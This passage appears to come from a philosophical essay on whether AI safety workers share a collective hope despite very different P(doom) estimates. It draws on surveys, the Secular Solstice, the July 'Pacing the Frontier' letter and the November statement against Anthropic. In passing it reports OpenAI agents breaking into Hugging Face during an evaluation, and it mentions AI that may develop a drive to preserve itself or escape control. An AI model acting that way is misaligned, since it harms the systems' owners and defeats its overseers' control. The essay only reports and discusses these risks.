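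Singing may also be the wrong sort of joint activity, since singing about the future doesn't make AI any safer. Similarly, soccer fans who chant together may all become more hopeful, but they aren't playing. Stockdale's stated condition mentions only "a collective action setting", which might include a stadium or a concert hall, but her explanation of it describes people who intend to pursue the outcome as a group.

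Some of the singers work on AI safety. The guest list included researchers from Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the nonprofit Redwood Research. For colleagues, the Solstice could strengthen a hope that comes from their common work, as a union's songs might. But people from rival organisations may not think they are pursuing the same goal, and some of the audience weren't working on AI safety.

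The script also contained little about this work. Three months before the event, Arnold asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which themes were missing from it. Claude noticed that it had no song about the daily work of trying to solve a problem without knowing whether the attempt would succeed. Arnold agreed, but the song Claude wrote wasn't very good, and he cut the whole segment because the Solstice was already too long.

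Other Solstices have treated hope differently. *Dying Outside, Part 2* (Finney, More and Alexander), a speech from the 2022 event, tells the story of Hal Finney, a programmer who kept writing code after motor neurone disease had paralysed him. Scott Alexander calls despair a failure of rationality, because despairing people change their beliefs by more than the bad news justifies. He praises Finney because Finney "fought hard, hoped for a miracle, but didn't depend on one". *Retrospective on Copenhagen Secular Solstice 2025* (2025) describes twelve people, nine of them regulars, celebrating around a table in a living room. The host asked them for more effort than usual. In a group that small, it's easy to see whether people are responding to one another.

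### Do only individuals hope?

A sceptic might say that Ruth, Ines and Tomas each hope, but that the group they form does not. Connor, in *Collective Emotions*, asks whether the idea of a collective emotion is credible or even intelligible, and answers, "Not really." He objects to the idea that a collective itself feels an emotion, but not to what he calls aggregate emotions, as when people in a football crowd come to have the same feelings, or feel pressure to show them.

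Stockdale's main reply is that hoping together feels different from hoping alone, and that reducing collective hope to individual hopes leaves out this difference. But a sceptic can accept the difference and say that each person just has a feeling about "us". Mowshowitz encourages readers to play the recording of the Solstice at home and sing along. Someone who did this alone might have the same sense of "we" as the people in the hall, so the feeling can't be enough to make a hope collective.

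Stockdale can give a better reply, because she agrees that individuals are the ones who feel. She quotes the philosopher Bennett Helm, who thinks that a group can have an emotion without having a mind of its own. A stadium wave consists entirely of people standing up and sitting down, but nobody can do one alone, because it happens only when people respond to their neighbours. Similarly, a collective hope could consist of individual feelings that people produce and sustain in one another.

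Connor might call this an aggregate emotion, in which case the disagreement is partly about words. Parallel and collective hope still differ in practice. A stranger waiting for a vaccine could go on hoping as before if other people stopped, but Ruth's hope might fade if her colleagues stopped meeting. Anyone who wants to keep a community hopeful needs to know which kind of hope its members have, whether or not groups have emotions.

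### When people go home

A hope that depends on joint activity may not last long after the activity ends. Stockdale accepts this dependence and asks which hopes people should try to keep when they "retreat to [their] homes and everyday lives". She thinks there are two good answers. People can follow the writer Rebecca Solnit and hope for small victories, or they can keep hoping for complete justice in the very distant future while looking for ways to make progress towards it now, which Milona calls patient hope.

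Patient hope is less useful to people who expect decisive AI systems within a few years, since they can't postpone success to a distant future. Small victories are easier to find. For example, a researcher can hope that a company will fix a dangerous flaw, and know within months whether it has. But a series of small victories might not prevent a catastrophe.

Commitments can outlast the mood in which people make them. If fifty people at a rally agree to meet every Thursday, they are still committed the next morning, when the excitement has gone. On Gilbert's account, none of them can cancel the commitment alone, and the others can complain if someone doesn't come. This makes Fife's claim important, because a hope that lasts one evening can have effects for years if it leads people to make new commitments. Lacelle-Webster's point about renegotiation matters too, since people who promised too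 much in their enthusiasm may later need to promise something more realistic.

Groups can also repeat the activity. The Solstice takes place every winter, and *Bay Summer Solstice 2026* (2026) invited people to march to the sea, singing and drumming, to watch the sun set. Cobb and Green argue that communities support people's hope through regular practices, much as parents encourage a baby by treating its babble as speech. Between gatherings, members who hold hope for others can provide some of this support by calling or visiting.

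There is some evidence that the feeling can last. When Mowshowitz wrote about the Berkeley Solstice, after the event but before New York's on 20 December, the words were still in his head. But he had been working on AI almost every day, so he may have been unusually likely to remember them. It would be more informative to ask everyone who attended, including those who went home angry and sad, how hopeful they felt a month later.

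None of these replies shows that hope lasts as long as the commitments it produces. People might keep meeting every Thursday out of loyalty after they had all stopped hoping. On Stockdale's account, they would still have a joint commitment but no collective hope.

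## What AI safety workers expect, and how far they differ

To judge whether AI safety workers keep going out of hope or only out of loyalty, it helps to know what they expect. Attendees of the Summit on Existential Security answered a survey about their expectations in February 2026, before the event. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs this small summit for leaders in the effort to prevent human extinction and comparable disasters.

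The 59 published estimates of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment had a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. The mean is higher because nine people (15%) put the chance at 70% or more. The most common answers were between 20% and 29%.

The middle half of the estimates for the chance of disaster ranged from 14% to 50%, so the disagreement wasn't confined to a few outliers. Someone at 14% thinks humanity is about six times as likely to avoid disaster as not, while someone at 50% considers both outcomes equally likely. Two people at the same gathering could have held estimates as far apart as 5% and 95%.

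The attendees agreed more about when AGI would arrive than about how much risk it posed. The organisers defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. The median attendee gave it an even chance of arriving by 2033, and 73% gave it at least an even chance by the end of 2035. People who expected AGI sooner tended to see more risk, but the correlation was only −0.25, which means that differences in expected dates account for roughly 6% of the variation in the risk estimates.

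Each date is also one person's midpoint, and that person may be very unsure of it. In the discussion under the survey, a commenter mentioned Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for the scenario *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would arrive by 2027, and a 90% chance that it would arrive by 2195. Another commenter rightly replied that this range shows how unsure one person is, not how much people disagree, and that a community can have a lot of one and little of the other.

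### Where they would put more effort

The attendees also rated whether the community should put more or fewer resources into each kind of risk, from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Takeover by misaligned AI, the danger most closely associated with the field, scored −0.14. Attendees who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards giving it more resources, while those who expected AGI later leaned substantially towards giving it fewer.

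The most popular cause was stopping people from using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent dictatorship. It scored +0.78, and 43 of the 59 wanted more or much more effort to go into it. Attendees also chose up to three kinds of work that they thought most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy and policy came near the top. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth of fourteen.

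Attendees may have had reasons for these answers other than despair about aligning AI or a belief that the problem was nearly solved. One attendee thought every cause on the list deserved much more support and had mostly rated them by how neglected they were. A commenter guessed that some people had imagined a fixed budget, in which more for one cause means less for another, while others had asked for more of everything. Attendees also disagreed about alignment itself in their memos for the summit. Some thought it could be solvable, and others thought that current models were already misaligned in ways that would be disastrous in more capable ones.

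### What the 25% covers

The question about extinction and disempowerment didn't mention AI, so attendees could include nuclear war and engineered pandemics. One attendee thought full extinction would be fairly hard to cause, and put most of the probability on indirect effects of technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapses. The 25% is therefore not strictly a median P(doom), though most people at this event probably had AI mainly in mind.

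Attendees also interpreted "disempowerment" differently. One would not have counted it as disempowerment if humans deliberately handed the future to a successor species that kept many human values. Another asked how much control most people have over their time even today.

A comment under the survey shows how much the interpretation of the question matters. The commenter put the chance of AI takeover within ten years at about 35%, added a sad-face emoji, and mostly agreed with the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who guessed that a takeover would lead to literal human extinction about 25% of the time. Together, these estimates imply about a 9% chance (0.35 × 0.25) of extinction from a takeover in those ten years. An answer of 9% would put the commenter in the least worried quarter of the attendees, while 35% would put them above the median.

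### Who answered

Readers also complained about the guest list. One described a loop in which organisers invite people partly because they agree with a set of ideas, give them memos by the figures most central to those ideas, poll them, and then report that leaders agree. One of the people behind the survey replied that attendees' own votes soon decided which memos were prominent, and that many people had probably answered the survey before reading any. One attendee estimated that about two and a half of the five other camps critics had listed were decently represented.

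Selection also happens much earlier, when people choose careers. People who think catastrophe is unlikely, or AGI is far off, seldom go into safety work. Suppose half of all AI researchers put the risk of catastrophe at 5% and half at 45%, and the worried half are five times as likely to go into safety work. The average estimate would be 25% among all researchers but about 38% among those who join ((5 + 5 × 45) ÷ 6), even though nobody has changed their mind.

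Using the survey to estimate the danger requires correcting for this. The correction matters less for studying hope within the community, because the people being studied are those who joined. For either purpose, the survey could misrepresent what the community as a whole expects if the organisers invited too few campaigners or too few academics.

### Outside the summit

In March 2026, Kestin and Soares compared their Harvard audience's answers with a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Grace and colleagues. The survey's figures are old for this subject, but Kestin and Soares still used them as their benchmark. Their audience had come to hear Soares talk about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

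| Group | Answers | Median | Mean | What the question covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | AI only, no end date |
| Summit attendees, February 2026 | 59 | 25% | 34% | Any cause, before 2100 |
| Harvard audience, March 2026, before the talk | 89 | 40–60% | 50.5% | AI only, if development goes on largely unimpeded |

These rows can't be read as a trend, because both the people and the questions changed. In the last row, most of the Harvard audience didn't claim to be experts on AI risk, yet they gave higher figures than people who work on it. The wording of their question and the title of the book explain some of the gap. People outside AI safety can also have a high P(doom), so a high figure doesn't show that someone works in the field.

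Other groups disagree among themselves even more than the summit attendees did. A commenter cited the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists and skilled forecasters estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. With seven answers of zero left out, the estimates ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th.

### Tools and agents

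In a survey for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field tried to find the beliefs behind such differences. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. Their answers fell into two clusters. People in the first saw AI as a controllable tool, thought catastrophic risks were overstated, and expected to be able to switch off a system that misbehaved. People in the second saw future AI as an agent that might develop a drive to preserve itself.

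Most safety researchers were in the second cluster. They disagreed more strongly than academics that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, averaging 1.29 against 2.93 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They also found it more plausible that existing methods could produce AGI, averaging 3.57 against 2.40.

Field also found that the people least familiar with ideas from AI safety were the least concerned. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew it only by name. This is the idea that advanced AI systems with different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Field suggests that people who want to communicate the risks should start by explaining such concepts. But concern could also lead to familiarity, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject.

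In the Harvard study, Kestin and Soares found no significant link before the talk between how much people knew about the arguments and how much risk they saw. Afterwards, nine of the fifteen people who had known only a little raised their estimates. None of the ten self-described experts did, and two lowered theirs. This is some evidence against the idea that people worry more as they learn more, though ten experts are too few to establish much and people who attend a talk like this aren't typical.

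Field's two clusters better explain why safety researchers differ from other AI researchers than why they differ from one another. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, most from a single fellowship in Cambridge, and these researchers largely rejected the "tool" view. Ines and Ruth could both reject it and still disagree about whether researchers will learn to control agent-like systems in time.

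Some of the variation may have no deep explanation. One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum said their P(doom) had fallen from 5% to about 1%, described it as a matter of "vibes", and said the post had taken about 30 minutes to write. The writer listed reasons for more worry as well as less, and a reader replied that it wasn't clear how they added up to a fivefold drop.

### "Have we already lost?"

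People reveal more about their outlook when they explain what they think has gone right and wrong. *Have we already lost?* (April 2026), a series of forum posts written quickly for a writing residency, describes what its author thinks went right and wrong with a plan that many AI safety workers had followed. The author helped write the original proposal for responsible scaling policies, under which AI companies promise to halt development if their models become too dangerous, so the posts are partly a review of the author's own work.

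As the author understood the plan in 2024, people would first gain time, mainly through those voluntary promises. They would then build AI systems that could double or triple the pace of research but were still weak enough to control, and use them to solve the problems humans couldn't solve in time. People had put the least effort into that last step, and many hoped to improvise. A commenter objected that this was the plan of one influential circle and that others in the field had been working on alternatives.

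By 2026, AI companies' safety promises looked weak. According to *Have we already lost?*, most companies had adopted looser policies than Anthropic's, and then Anthropic loosened its own. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, published on April Fools' Day, joked that the fools were the people who had believed the earlier versions, but also argued that breaking a promise has a downside for a company even when it has a strong reason to do so. In Gilbert's terms, such promises are fragile because each company makes its own and can drop it alone, which it couldn't do with a joint commitment.

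The author had other reasons for pessimism. AI was improving so fast that it might do nearly all coding by 2028. Ambitious research, such as the attempt to reverse-engineer how models work internally, hadn't produced major results. The US administration openly opposed "AI safety" and had undone measures the author considered promising.

The most disputed claim was that so many talented people had joined Anthropic that the community "does not really have an independent existence" outside it. One reader called this an exaggeration because there are many other organisations. Another found a version of it plausible for technical research but false for policy and public opinion. If the claim is even partly true, it could be hard to tell which collective hope people share, because colleagues at one company who say "we" may be hoping that humanity survives AI or that their employer wins the race.

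The author still answers no to the title's question, but counts the community as having lost only if doom has become both likely *and* effectively outside its control, so the answer isn't a forecast of success. Even at 95%, Ruth could also answer no, as long as she thinks her colleagues can still change the odds. A commenter found a different fault in the definition. The community could lose before humanity did, because others might still be able to steer events even if AI safety workers lost all influence.

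Several of the author's reasons for hope concern other people. Hardly anyone in AI companies or governments wants to die at the hands of a misaligned AI. American voters distrust the technology, though mostly because of lost jobs and electricity use. Government safety institutes and company safety teams had mostly survived. Anthropic, which is also among the author's reasons for gloom, had kept up with richer rivals. Improvised alignment methods had also kept working on more capable models than some people expected. The argument resembles James's in that the author lists conditions that make a good outcome a grounded possibility, without attaching a percentage to it.

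### After July

One of those conditions soon looked less certain. In April the author had written that models were bad at acting covertly without much prompting, and that nobody had seen them deliberately sabotage a lab's work. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation.

*The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a forum post written after the break-in, describes how the event changed its writer. In 2022, the writer read a famous list of reasons to expect doom and found it intellectually convincing, but did little about it because it "didn't feel that real". Even after getting more involved in AI safety, the writer still doubted, deep down, that extinction or a serious loss of control was plausible within a few years. The writer's gut feeling had differed from their stated opinion for about four years, and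 a survey would have recorded only the stated opinion.

People can also be more optimistic than their forecasts suggest. In *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*, a 2026 podcast interview, Liron Shapira puts the chance of doom at 50% and calls himself a techno-optimist about the short term. He expects AI to bring great benefits until somebody builds a superintelligence, and complains that nobody at AI summits is "appropriately freaked out". Two people can't represent the mood of a whole community in late 2026, but anyone guessing their feelings from their estimates would probably have been wrong.

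### What their work doesn't reveal

The summit attendees' estimates of extinction risk were high on average and varied widely, but they kept working in the same field and advising one another on how to divide its resources. Someone at 5% may think that even a small risk of extinction is too large to ignore, while someone at 95% may think that a small chance of survival is worth a career. Others may stay out of duty, like Sam, or because they like the work.

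The published results don't include a question about hope. To find out whether attendees are hopeful, the organisers could ask them how much they think the community's work changes the odds of a good outcome, and whether they dwell on that outcome or only on how unlikely it is. Asking whether that would change if their colleagues stopped would help to distinguish collective hope from parallel hope.

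## Sharing a hope while disagreeing about the odds

The summit attendees disagreed about the risk of catastrophe and still advised one another on how to reduce it. The standard account of hope and Stockdale's account of collective hope together suggest that people like them can also share a hope:

1. A person who hopes for an outcome wants it and thinks it possible but not certain.
2. People with very different credences can therefore have the same hope.
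3. Their hope becomes collective if acting together causes or strengthens it and they express it to one another.
4. People who have a common aim can do this whatever their credences.
5. Therefore, collective hope needs a common aim but not a common credence.

This argument is an inference, since Stockdale wasn't writing about P(doom).

People who assign different probabilities to an outcome can have the same hope, even if hope also requires seeing the possibility favourably. Someone who gives humanity a 5% chance can still see that chance favourably.

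Disagreement about the odds causes more trouble when people express their hopes. If Ines tells a meeting that things will probably be fine, Ruth may conclude that Ines hasn't understood the problem. If Ruth replies that they will probably all die, she may spoil the meeting for everyone else. They would do better to talk about something smaller, such as next month's experiment, which both can honestly say might work.

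The weakest step is the claim that people who share an aim can act on it together whatever odds they assign. They might want the same outcome but disagree about every way to bring it about.

### Three routes and no majority

Suppose Ines, Tomas and Ruth start a small group to prevent an AI catastrophe, and consider three routes to safety. On the technical route, researchers solve the alignment problem. On the regulatory route, national governments make AI companies follow strict safety rules. On the international route, the leading powers agree to limit AI development and inspect one another.

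Each member believes in a different route to avoiding catastrophe. The table shows how likely each member thinks it is that humanity will avoid catastrophe mainly by their route. They call a route open if it has at least a 1% chance.

| Route | Ines | Tomas | Ruth | Majority verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 94% | 0.5% | 0.5% | Closed |
| Regulatory | 0.5% | 74% | 0.5% | Closed |
| International | 0.5% | 0.5% | 4% | Closed |
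| Any of the three | 95% | 75% | 5% | Open |

If they vote on each route separately, they reject every one by two votes to one, yet they would all vote that at least one is open. Philosophers call this a discursive dilemma, in which majority voting leads people who are each consistent to inconsistent conclusions.

A group that voted on each route separately would cancel all its projects and disband, even though each member thinks a different one is worth pursuing. It would do better to vote on whether to continue and then let each member work on the route they favor. Ines would consider two-thirds of the group's work nearly useless, but she could accept that if she thought the others were doing no harm and that she might be wrong.

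Dividing the work also protects the group's hope. If talks on a treaty collapsed permanently, Ruth's estimate of the chance of avoiding catastrophe would fall from 5% to about 1%, but Ines's would stay at about 95% and Tomas's at about 75%. If alignment research failed instead, Ines's estimate would fall to about 17%, and she would need colleagues who still saw a way to avoid catastrophe.

Ruth thinks Ines is probably wasting her career, so their agreement is limited. But they want the same outcome and nobody rules out any route, which lets Ines have a faint hope even for Ruth's treaty.

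### What one action is worth at 5%, 25% and 95%

The three could also agree on a single action. Suppose they all think that an agreement allowing governments to slow AI development would halve the odds of catastrophe. Odds are the chance that something will happen divided by the chance that it won't, so Ruth's 95% means odds of 19 to 1. Halving them gives 9.5 to 1, or a chance of about 90.5%.

| Member | Risk without the agreement | Risk with it | Reduction |
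|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 5% | 2.6% | 2.4 points |
| Tomas | 25% | 14.3% | 10.7 points |
| Ruth | 95% | 90.5% | 4.5 points |

All three expect the agreement to help, and Tomas expects it to help most. If they thought instead that it would cut the risk itself by a fifth, Ines would expect the risk to fall by one percentage point, Tomas by five and Ruth by nineteen. Their P(doom) doesn't show which of them will value an action most.

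They could still disagree about whether to slow down, because doing so might delay cures for diseases. Suppose each would accept the delay only for a reduction of at least three points. Based on the figures in the table, Tomas and Ruth would support a slowdown and Ines would oppose it. But Ines might well support preparing for one, which requires much less sacrifice. People with different credences should therefore find it easier to agree on such preparations than on measures that require more sacrifice.

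### Disagreeing about a project without rejecting it

Citizens who disagree about what is just face a similar problem. In an essay on political hope in Big Think, the philosopher Titus Stahl starts from John Rawls's view that people in a free society will never agree on what is ultimately valuable and can expect to agree only on a few principles, such as basic human rights. But Stahl thinks they can still hope together that they will one day agree on a more ambitious idea of justice. This shared hope shows that they think everyone deserves a place in the project, even though they disagree about what it should be.

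Stahl argues that citizens can share a hope while disagreeing about the content of an ambitious project, but only if they are willing to explore such a project. He thinks politicians in Europe and the United States stopped talking about hope because a sizable minority rejected the idea of extending social justice at all. Other citizens can hope that this minority will change its mind, but the minority can't share that hope.

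Ines, Tomas and Ruth meet Stahl's condition because they all accept that people should look for a way to prevent an AI catastrophe. Someone who would be happy for AI to replace humanity doesn't meet it, and neither does someone who thinks the danger is imaginary and that every attempt to reduce it threatens progress. Ruth can't share her hope with either of them now, though she can hope to persuade them.

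In one way, the three have an easier task than Stahl's citizens, because they disagree more about facts than about values and can test some of their beliefs. But Stahl thinks hoping together for justice is good in itself, whatever happens later, because it supports citizens' self-respect. People hoping to prevent extinction may also respect one another more for it, but that respect isn't what they are hoping for.

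*Reconciliation or Anticipation?* (Huber 2024) also starts from Rawls, who wanted citizens' hopes to go beyond the society they live in without losing touch with it. To meet both aims, Huber distinguishes individual from collective levels of reasonable hope, with democratic institutions and practices mediating between them. In the three-route example, Ruth might reasonably hope for a treaty while the group hopes only that some route will succeed.

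Grant committees, conferences and forums are the closest things the AI safety community has to a parliament that mediates between its members' hopes, but members don't elect the people who run them. If a grant committee funds only technical research, Ruth's hope for a treaty has little influence on what the community tries to do.

Trust might make up for some of this. In *A Kantian Account of Political Hopes as Fundamental Hopes*, Li (2023) describes Huber's earlier argument that hope strengthens people's trust in their fellow citizens, which leads to a sense of acting together and then to collective hope. Li replies that people can also build trust in other ways, such as by showing empathy, and that only psychological research could establish whether hope is necessary. If Li is right, Ines and Ruth may not need to agree about the odds, or even feel hopeful, before they can trust each other.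 They might trust each other simply because they have worked together for years.

### What a survey about tax can show

In *The Hope Process and Social Inclusion*, Valerie Braithwaite (2004) developed a model of how a public can hope together. She based it on a survey of 2,040 Australians about their hopes, fears and actions concerning the tax system in 2000, the year Australia introduced a national goods and services tax.

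Under the three principles of Braithwaite's model, organisers should include the people concerned, let them contest the goals openly, and make the pathways towards those goals transparent. According to the model, people can then be certain that they matter to the process, even while they are uncertain and divided about the outcome.

Nobody can promise Ruth that humanity will survive, but an AI safety organisation's grant committee could apply this idea by publishing its criteria, letting her argue against its focus on technical research, and telling her why it accepted or rejected her proposal. She might then keep working with people whose forecasts she thinks are far too optimistic.

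Tax is a useful comparison because it affects nearly everybody, few people understand all of it, and people want different things from it. If Australians could take part in a common process despite those differences, disagreement about goals doesn't have to end cooperation. But one survey can't show that including people makes them hopeful, since hopeful people may be more willing to take part.

AI also differs greatly from tax. A parliament can amend a bad tax law the next year, and people who lose the argument can try again at the next election. Taxpayers find out what a tax does by paying it, whereas nobody has lived with a superintelligence. An Australian government can end an argument about tax by passing a law, but nobody has the authority to settle one between AI safety workers in Berkeley and a government in Beijing. Braithwaite's survey therefore offers some guidance on how to treat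 people who disagree, but none on whether they will find a solution in time.

### The July letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of rival AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that AI companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they didn't yet ask anyone to slow down.

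A copy of the signatures in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) lists 1,134 people who had signed by the end of that day, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz quotes a rough estimate that 4% of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed, but he notes that the share was much higher among the best-known names. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

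Seventy signatories left public comments, which suggest very different views of the danger. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, thought the most likely outcomes were good but that the risk of catastrophe was high enough to take seriously. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the pace of development was dangerous yet. His colleague Elizabeth Edwards-Appell called it "insane and suicidal" to build things smarter than humans without knowing how to control them.

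They also had different routes in mind. Zachary Kenton, who works on overseeing AI at Google, wanted time for technical research. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted binding regulation immediately. Ullas Gargi of Meta was inspired by the treaty to protect the ozone layer. Unlike Ines, Tomas and Ruth, these three didn't dismiss one another's routes, and a slowdown could help with all three routes.

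Mowshowitz thinks the organisers' wording made such broad support possible. They wrote "pace" instead of "pause", asked for preparation instead of action, and didn't spell out the risk of extinction. People could therefore sign without accepting any particular view of the danger. This is what we would expect from the example of the slowdown agreement, since even someone at 5% can support preparation that takes little effort.

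Vague wording also has a drawback. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that readers would take "emerging risks" to mean AI models that break out of a company's computers, while signatories could be thinking of machines that replace humanity. He would have preferred the letter to mention an option to *stop* before automated research got out of control. Mowshowitz agreed that this was better but thought the letter would have lost many signatures.

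Soares's complaint matters for hope as well as candour, because two people can sign the same sentence even if one hopes to prevent a few more break-ins and the other hopes to prevent extinction.

### What a signature shows

Some signatories did express hope. Vie McCoy of OpenAI, who looks forward to "a thousand beautiful futures" and doesn't want AI development to stop, said the letter was the first thing to make coordination seem possible. Alex Cloud of Anthropic was optimistic that a solution existed but didn't see how competition between companies could produce it.

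Others mainly expressed fear. David Clyde of OpenAI was afraid of every path he could see that didn't include a negotiated slowdown, and worried that the world wouldn't negotiate one fast enough. He signed anyway because he thought showing broad agreement was a valuable step. His comment is better evidence of fear than of hope, though people who fear an outcome usually hope to avoid it.

Signatories did not need to hope for a slowdown, and some agreed with little beyond the request itself. Danny Sawyer of Google thought an attempt to pace AI could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his endorsement conflicted because he was wary of what governments might do with the technology.

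The other 1,064 people on the first day's list left no comment, so their signatures show only that they supported the request. They didn't commit, jointly or individually, to slowing their own work. On Stockdale's account, people who spend weeks drafting a letter and recruiting colleagues might develop a collective hope by doing so, but someone who adds a name in a minute has hardly taken part in a joint activity. Also, 267 of the signatures were anonymous, which makes it hard for those signers to encourage anyone in particular.

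Signatures can still help people form a collective hope later. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed to help establish common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate. Jeff Klingner of Google thought coordination would become possible once people in different companies and countries saw that the others also wanted to slow down. Earlier in 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI had used similar reasoning in a letter urging limits on military AI. They wrote that the government's pressure on their companies would work only if none of them knew where the others stood. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that their stated purpose was to create "shared understanding and solidarity".

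The July letter also encouraged people who hadn't signed it. Mowshowitz wrote that it noticeably increased his hope that humanity would survive, partly because he hadn't known such a letter could get so much support. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo became more optimistic that people would choose wisely. Both revised their forecasts in response to evidence, which Mowshowitz had not done in his moment of hope at the Solstice.

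The evidence might turn out to be weak. One reader of Mowshowitz's post argued that employees' letters work when they pressure managers, but that this one was aimed at a government that doesn't want to give up control of a military technology. They compared the signatories to the physicists who opposed nuclear weapons and had little influence. Another reader, who sometimes talks to policymakers, replied that policymakers know they lack expertise and that public statements by credible people make it safer for them to act.

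### The November statement

A very different coalition formed in November. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement* and released it the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The signatories accused Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that it could escape human control. They also accused the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, weakening its safety pledges, and lobbying for regulation that served its own interests. They concluded that it was "not a safe AI company" and that people must reject its attempt to amass power.

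More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86*. They included Soares, the leaders of several groups that campaign for a pause in AI development, and Roman Yampolskiy, whose P(doom) is 99%. But they also included Guillaume Verdon, better known as Beff Jezos, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, and advocates of open-source AI, who want developers to release their models for anyone to use.

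*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, as saying that the coalition's members "disagree on almost everything". He thinks they are united by alarm at a company that has come to believe everyone will benefit if it dominates. They agreed on what to oppose, but if Anthropic lost its influence tomorrow, the campaigners for a pause would want its rivals to stop too, and Verdon would presumably want them to go faster.

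The coalition therefore shows that people can share a fear and a demand without sharing a larger hope. Its members could all hope that Anthropic becomes less powerful, and campaigning together could make that hope collective. But Verdon and the campaigners for a pause have no common project beyond that, so the coalition fails Stahl's condition in a way that Ines, Tomas and Ruth do not.

The July signatories had more in common, because they requested something they could later build. Even those who doubted that anyone should slow AI development could work on ways to verify an agreement. This gave them something they could all hope for, though it doesn't prove that they shared a hope.

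### When colleagues look like part of the danger

The two statements also suggest the most serious objection to the argument. People who want to avoid the same catastrophe may disagree so deeply about how to do it that they have no common project. Some think the most responsible people should race to build powerful AI first. Others want everyone to pause, and still others take jobs at AI companies to make their products safer. Each group may think the others are making catastrophe more likely.

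The problem can arise even between people who agree about the odds. Suppose Tomas and his friend Nadia both put the risk at 25%. Tomas takes a safety job at an AI company and thinks his work will lower the risk to 24.9%. Nadia thinks he will make the company look responsible and help it attract talent, which will raise the risk to 25.1%. She shares his aim but wants him to quit. She might work more easily with Ruth, who puts the risk at 95%, if Ruth also thought that safety researchers should leave AI companies.

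Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger both signed the July letter while working at Anthropic, and both thought AI posed a real danger of human extinction, but they made different decisions about staying at the company. Coxon resigned in September over the danger. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* quotes him saying that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, stayed. Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) quotes him putting the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%.

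An exchange on the forum LessWrong, in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, shows what such people disagree about. One person suggested trusting Anthropic's employees because they don't want OpenAI's AI to kill them. Another asked what good it would do if Anthropic built the fatal system a little earlier than OpenAI would have. Someone also claimed that AGI is coming whether people like it or not, and the reply was "Nope." Having careful people at the leading companies may help if AGI is coming anyway, but if the race can still be stopped, their joining it may make that harder.

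Some people think a pause would be the greater danger. Dylan Moore of OpenAI signed the July letter but wrote that the United States should avoid slowing down while its competitors continue. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, another signatory, worried that many pause proposals would put control of AI into a few hands.

A family can face the same kind of disagreement. Suppose two brothers have a sick mother, and one thinks an operation will save her while the other thinks it will kill her. Both hope she will recover, but they can't cooperate on the operation, and each may be angry with the other for putting her life at risk. They can still ask for a second opinion together. In AI safety, the equivalent would be a project that both sides support even though they oppose each other's main work.

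A law that slowed every company at once might be such a project. A company that races only because it expects others to race should welcome a law that stops them all. Anthony Aguirre, the president of the Future of Life Institute, signed the November statement. He wants Anthropic to stop pursuing self-improving AI and to push for a law that would make its competitors stop too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the July letter. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #81* that the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown in the days after Coxon resigned.

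But people can support "a law" without agreeing on what it should contain. The Future of Life Institute criticises Anthropic's leaked draft bill for weakening state regulation and failing to protect people from catastrophe. Stahl would allow disagreement about a law's content, as long as both sides were committed to finding a good one. Anthropic's critics doubt its commitment because they think it uses safety to promote itself. The hundreds of Anthropic employees who signed in July might reply that they publicly asked for tools that could slow their own company down.

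The two sides can cooperate without first settling who is sincere. The United States and the Soviet Union signed arms-control treaties without trusting each other, because each could check what the other was doing. Similarly, campaigners and AI companies could support the same rules if independent inspectors could enforce them. They would then have a common project, but they would be less likely to have a collective hope in Stockdale's sense, since people don't readily take encouragement from someone they suspect of lying.

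The objection therefore succeeds against the idea that everyone in AI safety shares one collective hope. They may all hope that humanity survives, but across the field this is mostly a parallel hope. It can become collective in smaller groups whose members think they are helping one another, even if they disagree about the odds. Someone can belong to several such groups at once. For example, an Anthropic researcher might work with the company's safety team during the week and campaign for a treaty with OpenAI and Google employees at weekends.

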